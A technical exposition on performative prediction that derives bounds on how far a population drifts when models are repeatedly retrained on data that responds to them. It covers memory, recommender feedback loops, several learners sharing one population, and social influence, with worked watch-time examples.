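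Suppose the watch-time site limits its predictions to between 0 and 3 hours. At ε = 0.9, the mean can then rise by at most 2.7 hours, compared with 9 without the cap. At ε = 2, twice the convergence threshold, it can rise by at most 6 hours. Retraining then gives predictions of 1, 3, 3 and so on, because every later mean is at least 3 and the cap keeps the prediction at 3. The models converge even though κ = 2, and the mean stays at 7 hours.

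The cap makes predictions less accurate. At ε = 2, the site predicts 3 hours for people who watch for 7, and the error remains no matter how often the site retrains. The bound also does not limit path length, as in the counterexample where retraining alternates between −1 and 1.

A penalty on large parameters can limit their size, as a cap would. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, the lender minimises the usual logistic loss plus (γ/2)‖θ‖², with γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. A classifier with all weights at zero has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on any population. The logistic loss is never negative, so the penalty on the best classifier can't exceed 0.69, which keeps ‖θ‖ below about 5.05. Applicants shift their controllable features by ε‖θ‖, so no applicant ever moves more than about 5.05ε standard deviations from their original features, whether or not the classifiers converge.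 At ε = 0.01 this is a twentieth of a standard deviation. At ε = 80, another value in the simulations, the bound is about 400 standard deviations, too large to be useful.

The range of the data also limits drift. A week has 168 hours, so mean weekly watch time cannot drift by more than 168 hours under any model. Such a bound is useful only if a drift as large as the whole range would be acceptable.

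### When smoothness fails

The drift bound relies on each shift being at most κ times the last, and that depends on smoothness in the data. Perdomo and colleagues show what can happen without it. Their counterexample uses the loss

ℓ = C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²,

where C is a large constant and every outcome y equals εθ. The second term makes the loss strongly convex. The first term switches off abruptly once yθ falls below −1, so a tiny change in y can change the slope of the loss by a large amount, and no finite β exists.

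Because C is large, the best model is the θ closest to 1 that brings yθ down to −1. If θ = 2, every outcome is 2ε, so the next model is −1/(2ε). That model makes every outcome −1/2, so the next model is 2 again. Retraining alternates between these two models forever, for any positive ε.

Small sensitivity does not keep the outcomes from moving, because the model moves further when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.01, the model jumps between 2 and −50, and the outcomes jump between 0.02 and −0.5. At ε = 0.0001, the model jumps between 2 and −5,000, and the outcomes still move by half a unit each round.

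If the same system starts from a baseline where every outcome is 0, an auditor who sees only the first round has no warning that the second shift will be much larger. The first model is θ = 1, which moves every outcome to ε, so with ε = 0.01 the first shift is 0.01. The next model is θ = −100, which moves every outcome to −1, a shift of 1.01, or 101 times the first.

### When κ reaches 1

Perdomo and colleagues use the response in the watch-time example for the case where the loss is well behaved but κ is 1 or more. This response has no stable point at ε = 1. When ε is above 1, there is again a stable point at 1/(1 − ε), but retraining moves the model away from it. At ε = 2, the stable point is a prediction of −1 hour, while a site that starts at θ = 1 goes on to predict 3, 7 and 15 hours.

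Over a limited number of rounds, the drift changes little as ε crosses the threshold of 1. After ten rounds the mean has risen by 9.5 hours at ε = 0.99, by 10 hours at ε = 1 and by 10.6 hours at ε = 1.01. The bound s0(1 − κᵏ)/(1 − κ) remains valid when κ is above 1, and at κ = 1 it becomes k × s0. For a site that expects to retrain ten times before replacing the whole system, the ten-round bound matters more than whether κ is above or below 1. The threshold matters over more rounds, because the drift eventually stops at 99 hours when ε = 0.99 but never stops when ε = 1.01.

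A κ above 1 also does not prove that retraining diverges. κ combines the worst case of the loss with the worst case of the response, and the two may never occur together in a real system. In the credit simulation, the theorem requires ε to be below γ/β, which is at most 0.027. Perdomo and colleagues tried only one value that met this condition, 0.01. Brown and colleagues adapted the simulation to include groups that respond at different speeds and found that retraining still converged at ε = 25. For the watch-time family, the threshold is exact, since Hardt shows that retraining without a penalty converges from every start only if the feedback strength is strictly between −1 and 1.

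Stable points may still exist when retraining cannot find them. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists for any finite ε if the parameter set is closed and bounded and the loss is convex and continuous. But in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete when κ is slightly above 1. That makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient method. Their hard cases include squared loss with a straight-line response, as in the watch-time example but with many parameters. They also prove that any method that learns about the population only by retraining can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These are worst cases, and many systems will be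 easier. In every case, the diameter bound still limits net displacement during the search.

### Several stable points

Above the threshold there can be more than one stable point, and where the process ends then depends on the starting population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell a 1950s argument by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon that shows why. If the outcome is plotted against the published prediction, with both between 0 and 1, a curve without jumps must cross the diagonal at least once, and the prediction comes true wherever it crosses. The curve can also cross three times, which gives three predictions that would come true.

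Suppose visitors ignore a video until the site promotes it heavily. Mean watch time is 1 hour for predictions up to 2 hours, rises by 3 hours for each extra hour predicted between 2 and 4, and stays at 7 hours after that. The stable predictions are 1, 2.5 and 7 hours. The sensitivity is 3, so κ = 3, but retraining still converges from every starting prediction.

| Baseline mean (hours) | Mean after each round | First shift | Final drift |
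|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.2, 1.6, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.6 | 2.8, 3.4, 5.2, 7 | 0.2 | 4.4 |

A 12-minute difference in the baseline grows to 6 hours. The two systems have the same response, the same κ and first shifts of the same size, so an auditor cannot use any of these quantities to predict which way viewing will go. Every baseline below 2.5 hours leads to 1 hour, and every baseline above it leads to 7. Control theorists call the set of baselines that lead to a stable point its region of attraction.

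Dong and Ratliff (2021), in *Which Echo Chamber?*, study regions of attraction with a simulated company that trains a classifier to choose whom to hire. Applicants come from two groups with the same distribution of productivity. If fewer than 30% of those hired come from group 1, fewer members of that group apply in the next round. If more than 30% do, the group's share of applicants grows, up to 50%. The simulation starts at 30% and updates the classifier with small gradient steps, each based on 100 applicants.

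The researchers ran it with one initial classifier that favoured group 1 and another that disfavoured it. After 300 updates, both classifiers had converged to nearly the same rule, which ignored group membership. In the first run group 1 was still part of the applicant pool, but in the second it had dwindled. An auditor who inspected only the final classifiers would find little difference between the two companies and no sign of bias in either. (As Dong and Ratliff acknowledge, the example needs some memory, because the next applicant pool depends on the last one.)

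Dong and Ratliff also prove a general result about a continuous-time version of retraining, in which the model changes smoothly instead of in rounds. A model is locally optimal after deployment if no nearby model has a lower loss once the population has responded. If the loss after deployment curves upwards enough around such a model, and the population's response disturbs the updates only slightly, then any process that starts close enough stays within a fixed radius r of it. Any two models along the way are then at most 2r apart, so by sensitivity their populations are at most 2εr apart, which is a local version of the diameter bound. When Dong and Ratliff made the applicant pool respond only weakly to hiring, group 1's share barely changed. With a stronger response, the process could leave the region where their guarantee applies.

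## Bounding drift when the population has memory

The bounds so far assume that people drop old habits as soon as the model changes. Real habits usually take longer to fade, and some may never do so. Depending on whether and how they fade, memory can leave the final drift unchanged, multiply it many times, or remove any limit on it.

Brown and colleagues add memory by replacing the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which gives the next population from the current population and the newly deployed model:

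Pₖ = Tr(Pₖ₋₁; θₖ).

Their motivating example is a bank that changes its lending rule. Loan applicants who want to look creditworthy start from their existing card balances and credit history, and some hear about the new rule later than others. The pool of applicants may therefore keep changing for several rounds even if the bank makes no further changes to the rule. The distribution map is the special case in which Tr's output does not depend on the current population.

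### The convergence condition with memory

Sensitivity now has to cover both inputs. Brown and colleagues call the transition map ε-jointly sensitive if, for all populations P and Q and all models θ and θ′,

W1(Tr(P; θ), Tr(Q; θ′)) ≤ ε W1(P, Q) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below 1, repeatedly deploying the same model makes any two starting populations converge, so the population settles at a state that depends only on the model. If ε is 1 or more, the population may never settle. For example, visitors could all alternate forever between watching for 1 hour one week and 3 hours the next, even if the model never changes.

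Retraining has converged only when the population and the model have both stopped changing. Brown and colleagues define a stable pair as a population P and a model θ such that deploying θ leaves P as it is, and θ is the best model for P. Their Theorem 4 states that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair, at a linear rate, if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

For the proof, let the gap between two starting points, (P, θ) and (Q, θ′), be W1(P, Q) + ‖θ − θ′‖. By joint sensitivity, the two populations are at most ε times this gap apart after one deployment. The models retrained on them are at most β/γ times as far apart as the populations, by the same lemma as in the memoryless proof. Adding the two distances gives a new gap of at most ε(1 + β/γ) times the old one.

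This condition is stricter than εβ/γ < 1. In the watch-time example, where β = γ, it lowers the permitted ε from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues show with their Example 4 that the stricter condition is necessary. In watch-time terms, next week's mean is

1 + ε × (this week's mean) + ε × (the prediction).

Retraining sets the prediction θ equal to this week's mean, m, so each round turns m into 1 + 2εm. At ε = 0.6, the mean rises from 1 hour to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 hours and keeps growing. Without memory, the mean would respond as 1 + 0.6θ and settle at 2.5 hours.

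### Separating persistence from response

Joint sensitivity uses one constant for two different things: how much of the current population carries over, and how strongly people react to the model. A drift bound is more informative if these have separate constants. Suppose that

W1(Tr(P; θ), Tr(Q; θ′)) ≤ a W1(P, Q) + b‖θ − θ′‖.

The persistence, a, is the largest share of a difference between two current populations that can remain in the next round under the same model. The response, b, is the largest change in the next population per unit of change in the model. Setting a = 0 and b = ε gives ordinary sensitivity, and setting a = b = ε gives joint sensitivity.

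The drift bound then follows as it did without memory. One round of retraining turns a population P into Tr(P; G(P)), where G(P) is again the best model for P. For any two populations,

W1(Tr(P; G(P)), Tr(Q; G(Q))) ≤ a W1(P, Q) + b‖G(P) − G(Q)‖ ≤ (a + bβ/γ) W1(P, Q).

Write ρ for a + bβ/γ. If the site trains its first model on the baseline, each shift in the population is at most ρ times the one before. When ρ is below 1, the final net displacement d therefore satisfies

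s0/(1 + ρ) ≤ d ≤ s0/(1 − ρ), where 1 − ρ = 1 − a − bβ/γ.

After k rounds, displacement is at most s0(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

The same constants show how far a short experiment can mislead. Suppose the site holds one model fixed until its visitors settle, and then does the same with another. If the settled populations are P and Q, each reproduces itself under its own model, so W1(P, Q) ≤ a W1(P, Q) + b‖θ − θ′‖, and therefore

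W1(P, Q) ≤ b/(1 − a) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

Brown and colleagues prove this with a single constant, as ε/(1 − ε). A test that switches models for one week measures something like b, while the eventual response can be as large as b/(1 − a), which is ten times b at a persistence of 0.9. Convergence also depends on b/(1 − a), because ρ is below 1 exactly when b/(1 − a) × β/γ is below 1. The original convergence condition therefore still applies when the population has memory, provided that ε describes populations that have finished adjusting.

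### A delayed or gradual response

Suppose that in each weekly round a random 1% of visitors adjust to the current model and the other 99% keep their habits. Brown and colleagues write this kind of memory as

Tr(P; θ) = (1 − δ)P + δD(θ),

where δ is the share of people who respond in each round. (This is their Example 2.) Persistence is 1 − δ and the response is δε.

With ε = 0.9 and the usual baseline of 1 hour, the mean would rise by 0.9 hours if everyone responded to the first prediction, θ = 1. Only 1% do, so it rises by 0.009 hours, or 32 seconds. But ρ is now 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999, so the bound on final drift is 0.009/0.001 = 9 hours. The mean eventually rises by the full 9 hours, the same rise as without memory.

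The share δ has no effect on the endpoint. It is a factor of both the first shift and 1 − ρ, which equals δ(1 − κ), so it cancels.

| Share responding each round | First shift (hours) | Rounds until half the drift has happened | Final drift (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 69 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 693 | 9 |

If rounds are weekly, 693 rounds take more than 13 years. In the first year the mean rises by 27 minutes, and no single week adds more than 32 seconds. Someone who wrongly assumed that the population had no memory would multiply the first shift by 1/(1 − 0.9) and forecast a total shift of 0.09 hours, 1% of the true total.

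Theorem 4 does not cover this example. A single ε would have to be at least 0.99 to account for the persistence, and 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which exceeds 1. Retraining still converges because the response is weak enough to offset the high persistence.

The direction of the response matters even more than it did without memory. If higher predictions reduce viewing, so that D(θ) has mean 1 − 0.9θ, the first shift is still 0.009 hours and ρ is still 0.999, but the mean settles only 0.47 hours below the baseline. Given only s0 and ρ, the final drift could be anything from 16 seconds to 9 hours.

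People may also respond fully but late. In Example 1 of Brown and colleagues, the population has k groups of equal size. One group responds to the current model, the next to the model from one round ago, and so on. Suppose the watch-time site has three such groups and ε = 0.5. After the first deployment, only the group that responds to the current model has moved, from 1 hour to 1.5, so the overall mean rises from 1 hour to 1.17. The next two means are 1.36 and 1.59 hours, and the mean eventually settles at 2, as it does when everyone responds at once.

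Here the bound with a and b does not limit the drift, although the drift is finite. If two populations differ only in their best-informed group, that difference passes in full to the next group in the following round, so a = 1, and it takes k rounds to disappear. Brown and colleagues therefore needed a separate proof, and showed that retraining still converges to the memoryless stable point whenever εβ/γ is below 1.

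For both of these response patterns, the endpoint is the same as without memory, so the memoryless bound on final drift still works if we replace the observed first shift with the full response to the first model, W1(P₀, D(θ₁)). With three groups, this full response is 0.5 hours and the bound is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 hour, which is correct. In practice, using this bound requires knowing the full response in advance or waiting to observe it.

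*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* models gradual response in more detail. A loan applicant may need months to build a credit history, so in each round a random subset of applicants notice the current model and take one step towards the profile that would suit them best. If the bank froze its model, the applicants' data would settle at D(θ). Instead, the bank updates after every sample, long before applicants have finished adjusting. The paper proves that the bank's model still approaches the memoryless stable point, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates.

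### A response added to the current population

In the examples so far, a visitor who responds to the new model drops the old habit. Memory has a different effect when the visitor adds the response to the old habit, as in Example 4, where next week's mean is 1 + ε × (this week's mean) + ε × (the prediction).

If ε = 0.49, just inside the convergence condition, and the mean starts at 1 hour, the first round raises it to 1.98 hours, so s0 = 0.98. Each later shift is 0.98 times the one before, so the shifts add up to 0.98/0.02 = 49 hours. Without memory, a response of 1 + 0.49θ would move the mean by 0.96 hours in total.

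If visitors ignored the predictions, habit alone would make the mean follow 1 + 0.49m and settle at 1.96 hours, a rise of 0.96. The response to the model alone would also raise the mean by 0.96 hours, but together they raise it by 49.

That calculation also shows that viewing would have risen a little from the baseline of 1 hour even without a model. To isolate the model's effect, suppose that habits fade towards 1 hour, so that next week's mean is 1 + a(m − 1) + 0.49θ. The first shift is then 0.49 hours at every level of persistence, and the final drift is 0.49/(0.51 − a).

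| Persistence a | First shift (hours) | Final drift (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 8.2 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 24.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | no limit |

An investigator who knew the first shift and the exact response to the model could not tell these five sites apart. A rough estimate of the persistence a would not help much either, because raising a from 0.45 to 0.49 triples the drift.

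The eventual response, b/(1 − a), accounts for the difference between the two kinds of memory. When people respond gradually, b falls in proportion to 1 − a as persistence a rises, so the eventual response stays at ε. When the response is added to the habit, b stays the same as a rises, so the eventual response grows. At a = b = 0.49, it is 0.96 hours per hour predicted, close to the level at which retraining stops converging.

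A cap on the model's parameters still limits drift when ρ is 1 or more, as long as a is below 1. If no two models are more than Δ apart and the set includes a null model, each round adds at most bΔ to the displacement that persists from earlier rounds, so the total cannot exceed bΔ/(1 − a). In Example 4 at ε = 0.6, uncapped retraining diverges. Without the model's influence, mean viewing settles at 2.5 hours. If the site starts there and limits its predictions to between 0 and 3 hours, the mean rises to 4, then 5.2, and settles at 7. The drift is 4.5 hours, which equals the bound of 0.6 × 3/0.4.

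### A population that keeps every change

At a = 1, nothing pulls the population back. ρ is then at least 1 however weakly the population responds to the model, so the bound no longer applies.

Suppose that each day the site's ranking adds 0.01 hours to visitors' weekly viewing, whatever the model predicts, and that visitors keep the habit. After 365 daily rounds, the mean has risen by 3.65 hours, and it keeps rising. The response b is zero, the lowest possible per-step sensitivity to the model, because any two models lead to the same next population. Drift still has no limit, and capping the predictions would not limit it either.

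If the daily addition is proportional to the prediction, at 0.01θ hours per round, the first shift is still 0.01 hours. But retraining raises the prediction along with the mean, so the mean grows by 1% a day and has risen by 36.8 hours after 365 rounds.

A small amount of forgetting restores a limit on drift. If visitors lose 1% of their extra viewing each day while the ranking adds a constant 0.01 hours, the extra viewing levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 hour. If they lose 0.1% a day, it levels off at 10 hours. Early on, forgetting makes little difference. After 30 days, extra viewing is 0.30 hours with no forgetting and 0.26 hours with 1% forgetting, a difference of about two and a half minutes a week.

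### A published bound on the shift over several rounds

Rodemann and colleagues prove a drift bound for populations with memory, as a step towards their results on how well models generalise. They assume joint sensitivity with a single ε. They also assume that at most m of n people change their data in any round, and that no two possible data points are more than a distance Z apart. Writing r for ε(1 + β/γ), their Lemma 3.5 for W1 states that after T rounds

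W1(P₀, P_T) ≤ (rᵀ − 1)/(r − 1) × (m/n) × Z,

where the first fraction equals T if r = 1. The proof adds up successive shifts, each at most r times the last, as in the derivation above. It then replaces the first shift with their single-round limit, (m/n) × Z. As the number of rounds grows, the bound levels off if r is below 1, rises in a straight line if r equals 1, and rises exponentially if r is above 1.

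No population can move further than Z on average, so the bound becomes useless once the product of its first two factors is at least 1. The table shows when this happens if 1% of people respond in each round.

| r | First factor after 50 rounds | Rounds until the bound is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | never |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 1,164 | 26 |

When r is above 1, the lemma's own assumptions give a tighter bound. Every shift, not only the first, is at most (m/n) × Z, so T rounds move the population by at most T × (m/n) × Z, whatever r is. With 1% responding, this bound is half of Z after 50 rounds, whereas the lemma's bound at r = 1.1 is nearly 12 times Z.

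The lemma is weakest when many people each respond a little. In the watch-time example every visitor responds, so m/n is 1 and from the first round the bound equals Z, the full 168 hours in a week. Measuring the first shift directly avoids this problem.

Using a single ε can make the bound even looser. For the site where 1% of visitors respond each week and ε is 0.9, r is 1.98, and the lemma's first factor after 50 rounds is about 700 trillion. With separate constants for persistence and response, the factor is 49, and multiplying it by the first shift of 0.009 hours gives the true drift of 0.44 hours.

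### What recommender users might resemble

Which of these kinds of memory applies is an empirical question, but most of the relevant work on recommender systems uses models. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) define harm as a form of net displacement. They represent a user's interest in each item by a number that can rise or fall after each recommendation. Interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from the initial interests has no upper limit over time, even if they sometimes move back toward where they started. They are strongly degenerate if the distance grows without limit and stays large. The distance is measured for each person separately, so movements by different people can't cancel out as they can in W1.

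In the simplest version, each time the user sees an item, interest changes from μ to (1 + k)μ + c. The size of 1 + k serves as the persistence. If it is below 1, interest settles. If k is 0, interest moves by c every time, as in the example of 0.01 hours a day. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. Jiang and colleagues set aside k = 0 because an exact zero has probability zero in practice. That is mathematically fair, but a k of −0.0001 would look just like zero for the first thousand recommendations.

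They also prove two theorems for interests that change partly at random. Weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance of a further rise whenever interest is above a certain level and some chance of a further fall whenever it is below. These conditions are broad enough to include some users whose drift would not be a concern. For example, interest that returned halfway to its usual level after every recommendation, plus some normally distributed noise, would meet them, although a large excursion might take longer than a lifetime to occur.

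Strong degeneracy also requires that the average change point outwards by at least some fixed amount whenever interest is already extreme, and that no single change exceed a fixed size. The theorem therefore assumes a cap on each step, and interest still goes to infinity.

In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 5 out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in each item starts between −1 and 1 and moves by at most 0.01 each time the user sees that item. Showing the same item at every step could therefore move its score by as much as 50, while choosing at random would show each item about 250 times and could move its score by about 2.5. All five recommenders tested pushed the user away from the initial interests, and random choice did so most slowly. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was among the fastest, so better predictions made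 the drift faster.

Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item degenerates in their simulation, but this result needs some caution because they drew each item's step size from between −0.01 and 0.01. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which pulls interest back towards zero. Their theorem on strong degeneracy does not apply to those items.

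The measured drift also depends on the scale. Interest can keep growing without limit after click probability has nearly stopped changing. An interest of 5 already gives a click probability of 99.3%, so a site that tracked clicks would see almost no change as interest went from 5 to 50.

A model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, keeps preferences within a bounded range and still shows how little a small step guarantees. They represent a person's preferences as an arrow of length 1 and each item as another such arrow. If the angle between the two is below 90°, the person likes the item. Seeing a liked item turns the preference arrow towards it, and seeing a disliked item turns the arrow away. If p is the preference arrow and q the item, the new arrow is

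p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets the size of the step.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that when the site recommends one item repeatedly, the person's preferences converge to that item if they initially liked it at all, and to its exact opposite if they disliked it. Each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle between the preferences and their limit by 1 + η. At η = 0.01, no recommendation turns the preferences by more than 0.3°, yet someone who starts 89° from the item is within 1° of it after 814 recommendations. A smaller step size slows convergence without changing the limit, so at η = 0.001 the same shift takes about 8,100 recommendations.

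Preferences end up at the item even if people become less responsive over time. When the step shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recommendations, the same shift can take about 3,300 recommendations. Near 90° from the item, the model magnifies small differences between people, so no persistence below 1 could describe it. For example, two people who start at 89° and 91° from the item end up facing in opposite directions.

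The outcome depends on both the person and what the site recommends. If the site alternates between two items at equal angles on either side of someone's preferences, the two pushes cancel on average. Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can similarly keep preferences roughly constant if it has varied enough content to choose from. They also cite evidence that people tire of overly similar content, which would counteract the reinforcement their model assumes.

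A population's memory includes its makeup, which changes as people join and leave, as well as its members' habits and tastes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies a population of groups whose behaviour never changes. Groups that receive more accurate predictions grow as satisfied users invite others, and groups that receive less accurate ones shrink. The memory in this model is each group's current share of the population.

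They prove that if a site trains a classifier once and never updates it, the group it classifies most accurately eventually takes over the whole population. Suppose two groups start with equal shares, the classifier is right 81% of the time for one and 80% for the other, and each group grows in proportion to its accuracy. The first group's share rises from 50% to 50.3% after one round and reaches 99% after 370. Because the model never changes, a bound on how strongly the population responds to model changes does not limit this drift. Measured accuracy rises throughout because the group that is easier to predict makes up a growing share of users.

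Saig and Rosenfeld find that even when the model is retrained with unlimited data and computing power, one group still tends to take over, and any mixture in which several groups survive is unstable. Practical shortcuts, such as training on a substitute for the true error rate, can make coexistence stable.

Field studies do not settle which of these models is closest to real users. Jiang and colleagues review several and describe the findings as conflicting. In one, Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films recommended to MovieLens users, and the range those users engaged with, narrowed over time. In another, Bakshy and colleagues found that people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers on Facebook. Neither finding, as reviewed there, gives a value for persistence, which would require knowing how much of a change remains after the recommendations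 that caused it stop.

Persistence probably also depends on what is being measured. The mix of videos on a page can change back as soon as the site changes its ranking, while a viewing habit might take months to fade, and someone who has left the site may never return. Persistence also depends on the length of a round. A habit that loses 1% of its strength a day has a persistence of 0.99 with daily retraining, 0.93 with weekly retraining and 0.03 with yearly retraining. A single value of a for "the users" would hide these differences, and the slowest-fading component can dominate the drift in the long run.

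## Accounting for other systems, social influence, outside change and noise

The bounds so far apply to a single site whose visitors react independently to its predictions while nothing else changes. Real visitors use several sites, copy one another and respond to events unrelated to any model. So even if a site measures its own ε correctly and keeps κ well below 1, the system it belongs to can still drift a long way.

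### Several systems that share one population

Suppose ten video sites share the same visitors, and each site predicts their total weekly watch time from the same audience survey. Whenever any site raises its prediction by an hour, it promotes its videos more and total viewing rises by 0.09 hours. Mean watch time is then

1 + 0.09(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₀).

If one site uses a model and the other nine keep θ = 0, the mean settles at 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.099 hours, a drift of 0.099 hours. The drifts from ten such tests add up to 0.99 hours. But when all ten sites retrain, each predicts the current mean m, so the next mean is 1 + 0.9m, and the mean settles at 10 hours, a drift of 9 hours.

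The tests miss most of the drift because each site trains on viewing that the other nine caused. If one site's promotion raises the mean, all ten raise their predictions in the next round. A test that freezes nine of the models keeps those nine from responding, so it measures a sensitivity of 0.09 however many sites there are.

The drift bound extends to this case if the contraction factors are added up. For any two populations P and Q, the models that site i would fit to them are at most β/γ × W1(P, Q) apart, where β and γ are that site's values. Switching site i from one of these models to the other moves the population by at most κᵢ W1(P, Q). Switching the sites one at a time and adding up these shifts shows that a full round multiplies distances by at most K = κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ. If K is below 1, the final net displacement is at most s0/(1 − K), where s0 is now the shift when all the sites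 launch together. In the example, s0 = 0.9 and K = 0.9, so the bound is 9 hours.

| Sites with ε = 0.09 | K | Final drift (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit |

The twelfth site has the same model and the same sensitivity as the first. Any limit on drift would have to apply to the sum of the effects across sites, which no site can calculate from its own tests.

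It is also hard to say how much of the drift any one site causes. If one of the ten sites drops its model, the mean falls from 10 hours to 9.1 at once, and then to 5.3 as the other nine retrain. By this test, the site was responsible for 4.7 hours, 48 times what it would have added alone. Adding up this figure for all ten sites gives 47 hours, over five times the actual drift.

Testing sites separately can also overstate drift. Suppose one site's predictions raise viewing and another's reduce it, so that the mean is 1 + 0.5θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ hours. Retraining only the first site would raise the mean by 1 hour, and retraining only the second would lower it by a third of an hour. When both retrain, they predict the same number, so their effects cancel and the mean stays at 1. The bound gives no limit here because K is 1, even though there is no drift.

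### Convergence and chaos with several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) proves a convergence theorem for a more general setting, in which each system may train on data from its own population and every population may respond to every model. In one example, several mapping apps forecast travel times on the same roads. Drivers choose routes based on all the forecasts, and every app then trains on the resulting traffic.

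Their sensitivity εᵢ is the largest ratio of movement in system i's population to movement in the combined list of all the systems' parameters. When each system's loss depends only on its own model, they prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable set of models if

(ε₁β₁/γ₁)² + (ε₂β₂/γ₂)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γₙ)² < 1.

The contraction factor is the square root of the left side. For the ten video sites, raising every prediction by 1 hour changes the combined list by √10 = 3.16 and the population by 0.9 hours. Each εᵢ is therefore 0.9/3.16 = 0.285. The squares of the ten εᵢ add up to 0.81, so the contraction factor is 0.9, the same as K.

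The condition can be stricter than necessary. If each site had separate visitors, each εᵢ would be 0.09 and every site would converge on its own. With 124 such sites, the sum of the εᵢ² is 124 × 0.0081 = 1.004, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the sites don't affect one another.

Each system in this theorem needs only its own data to retrain, so its engineers need not know that the other systems exist. The engineers at one of the ten video sites would see the population keep rising by more than their own tests predict, and they could not find the cause in their records.

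In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study what can happen when the agents' collective influence is large. Their agents all predict one outcome from the same features, as hedge funds might predict a price. Each agent's model is a set of non-negative feature weights that add up to 1. The outcome falls by λᵢ for each unit that agent i predicts, and the sum of the λᵢ is the collective influence, L. In each round, the agents take one step of exponentiated gradient rather than retraining fully. This method multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A learning rate η sets the size of the step.

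Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the agents converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough for the given influences. They also prove that, with two features that are not too strongly correlated, every common learning rate, however small, has a carrying capacity, and the models can behave chaotically once L reaches it. They use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting models such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and repeatedly separate.

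Their simulation shows roughly where the trouble begins. All agents start from the same model, so one number describes them, the weight p on the first feature. The next weight is

p/(p + (1 − p)e^{u(p − 0.7)}), where u = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight is 0.7. Near it, one round multiplies a small deviation by 1 − 0.21u, so deviations shrink only if u is below about 9.5. At η = 0.05, that requires L to be below 8.5. If each agent has an influence of 1, eight agents settle but nine do not. At L = 14 the simulated weight moves chaotically, even when the agents estimate the slope from small samples. Halving the learning rate raises the threshold for L to about 18, so smaller updates allow more agents but do not remove the limit.

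Net displacement stays bounded even under this kind of chaos. The weights stay between 0 and 1, so for a given L the populations stay within a fixed distance of one another. Path length still grows without limit, because a path of finite length would have to converge. The population's position in a given round is also hard to predict, since small errors in the starting weights can grow quickly.

It is unclear how well this result applies to real markets, because it depends on bounded weights, identical agents and a response that always opposes the prediction. But it does show that systems can be unstable together even when each one updates slowly.

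A weaker kind of stability needs no condition on sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers a mixture in which each system picks at random from the models it has deployed so far. The mixture is stable if no system could have lowered its average loss over the populations in the rounds so far by using one fixed model throughout. The paper proves that many standard learning rules reach this kind of stability, with one system or several, however the populations respond.

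Retraining on all past records instead of only the latest ones does not limit drift either. The paper returns to the population whose outcomes flip between 1 and 0 as θ crosses ½, and has a single system retrain this way. The models approach ½ and the mixture of past records becomes stable. But the models keep alternating between ½ and just below it, so every outcome switches between 0 and 1 and the path length grows by 1 in each round.

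### Visitors who follow one another

Social influence can make a population much more sensitive than any of its members. Suppose a visitor's watch time depends partly on what everyone else watches:

y = 0.2 + 0.8m + 0.1θ,

where m is the population mean. The weight of 0.8 on other people's viewing is invented, but the form is a common-sense one, since people watch what their friends talk about. If the site raises its prediction by an hour and only one visitor sees the change, that visitor watches for 0.1 hours longer.

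If everyone sees the change, the mean must satisfy m = 0.2 + 0.8m + 0.1θ, which gives m = 1 + 0.5θ. The population's sensitivity is 0.5, five times the individual response. A one-unit increase in θ directly adds 0.1 hours to each person's watching. Because others are watching more, each person then adds another 0.08 hours, then another 0.064, and so on, for a total increase of 0.5 hours.

Repeated retraining then amplifies the larger number. With an individual response of 0.1, the mean drifts by 0.11 hours without social influence and by 1 hour with a social weight of 0.8. In general, if b is the individual response and w the social weight, the final drift is b/(1 − w − b).

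| Social weight w | Population sensitivity | Final drift when b = 0.1 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.88 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | no limit |

The social weight w appears in the same place as persistence did in the bound for populations with memory. If visitors followed last week's mean instead of this week's, w would be the persistence, and the mean would reach the same endpoint more slowly.

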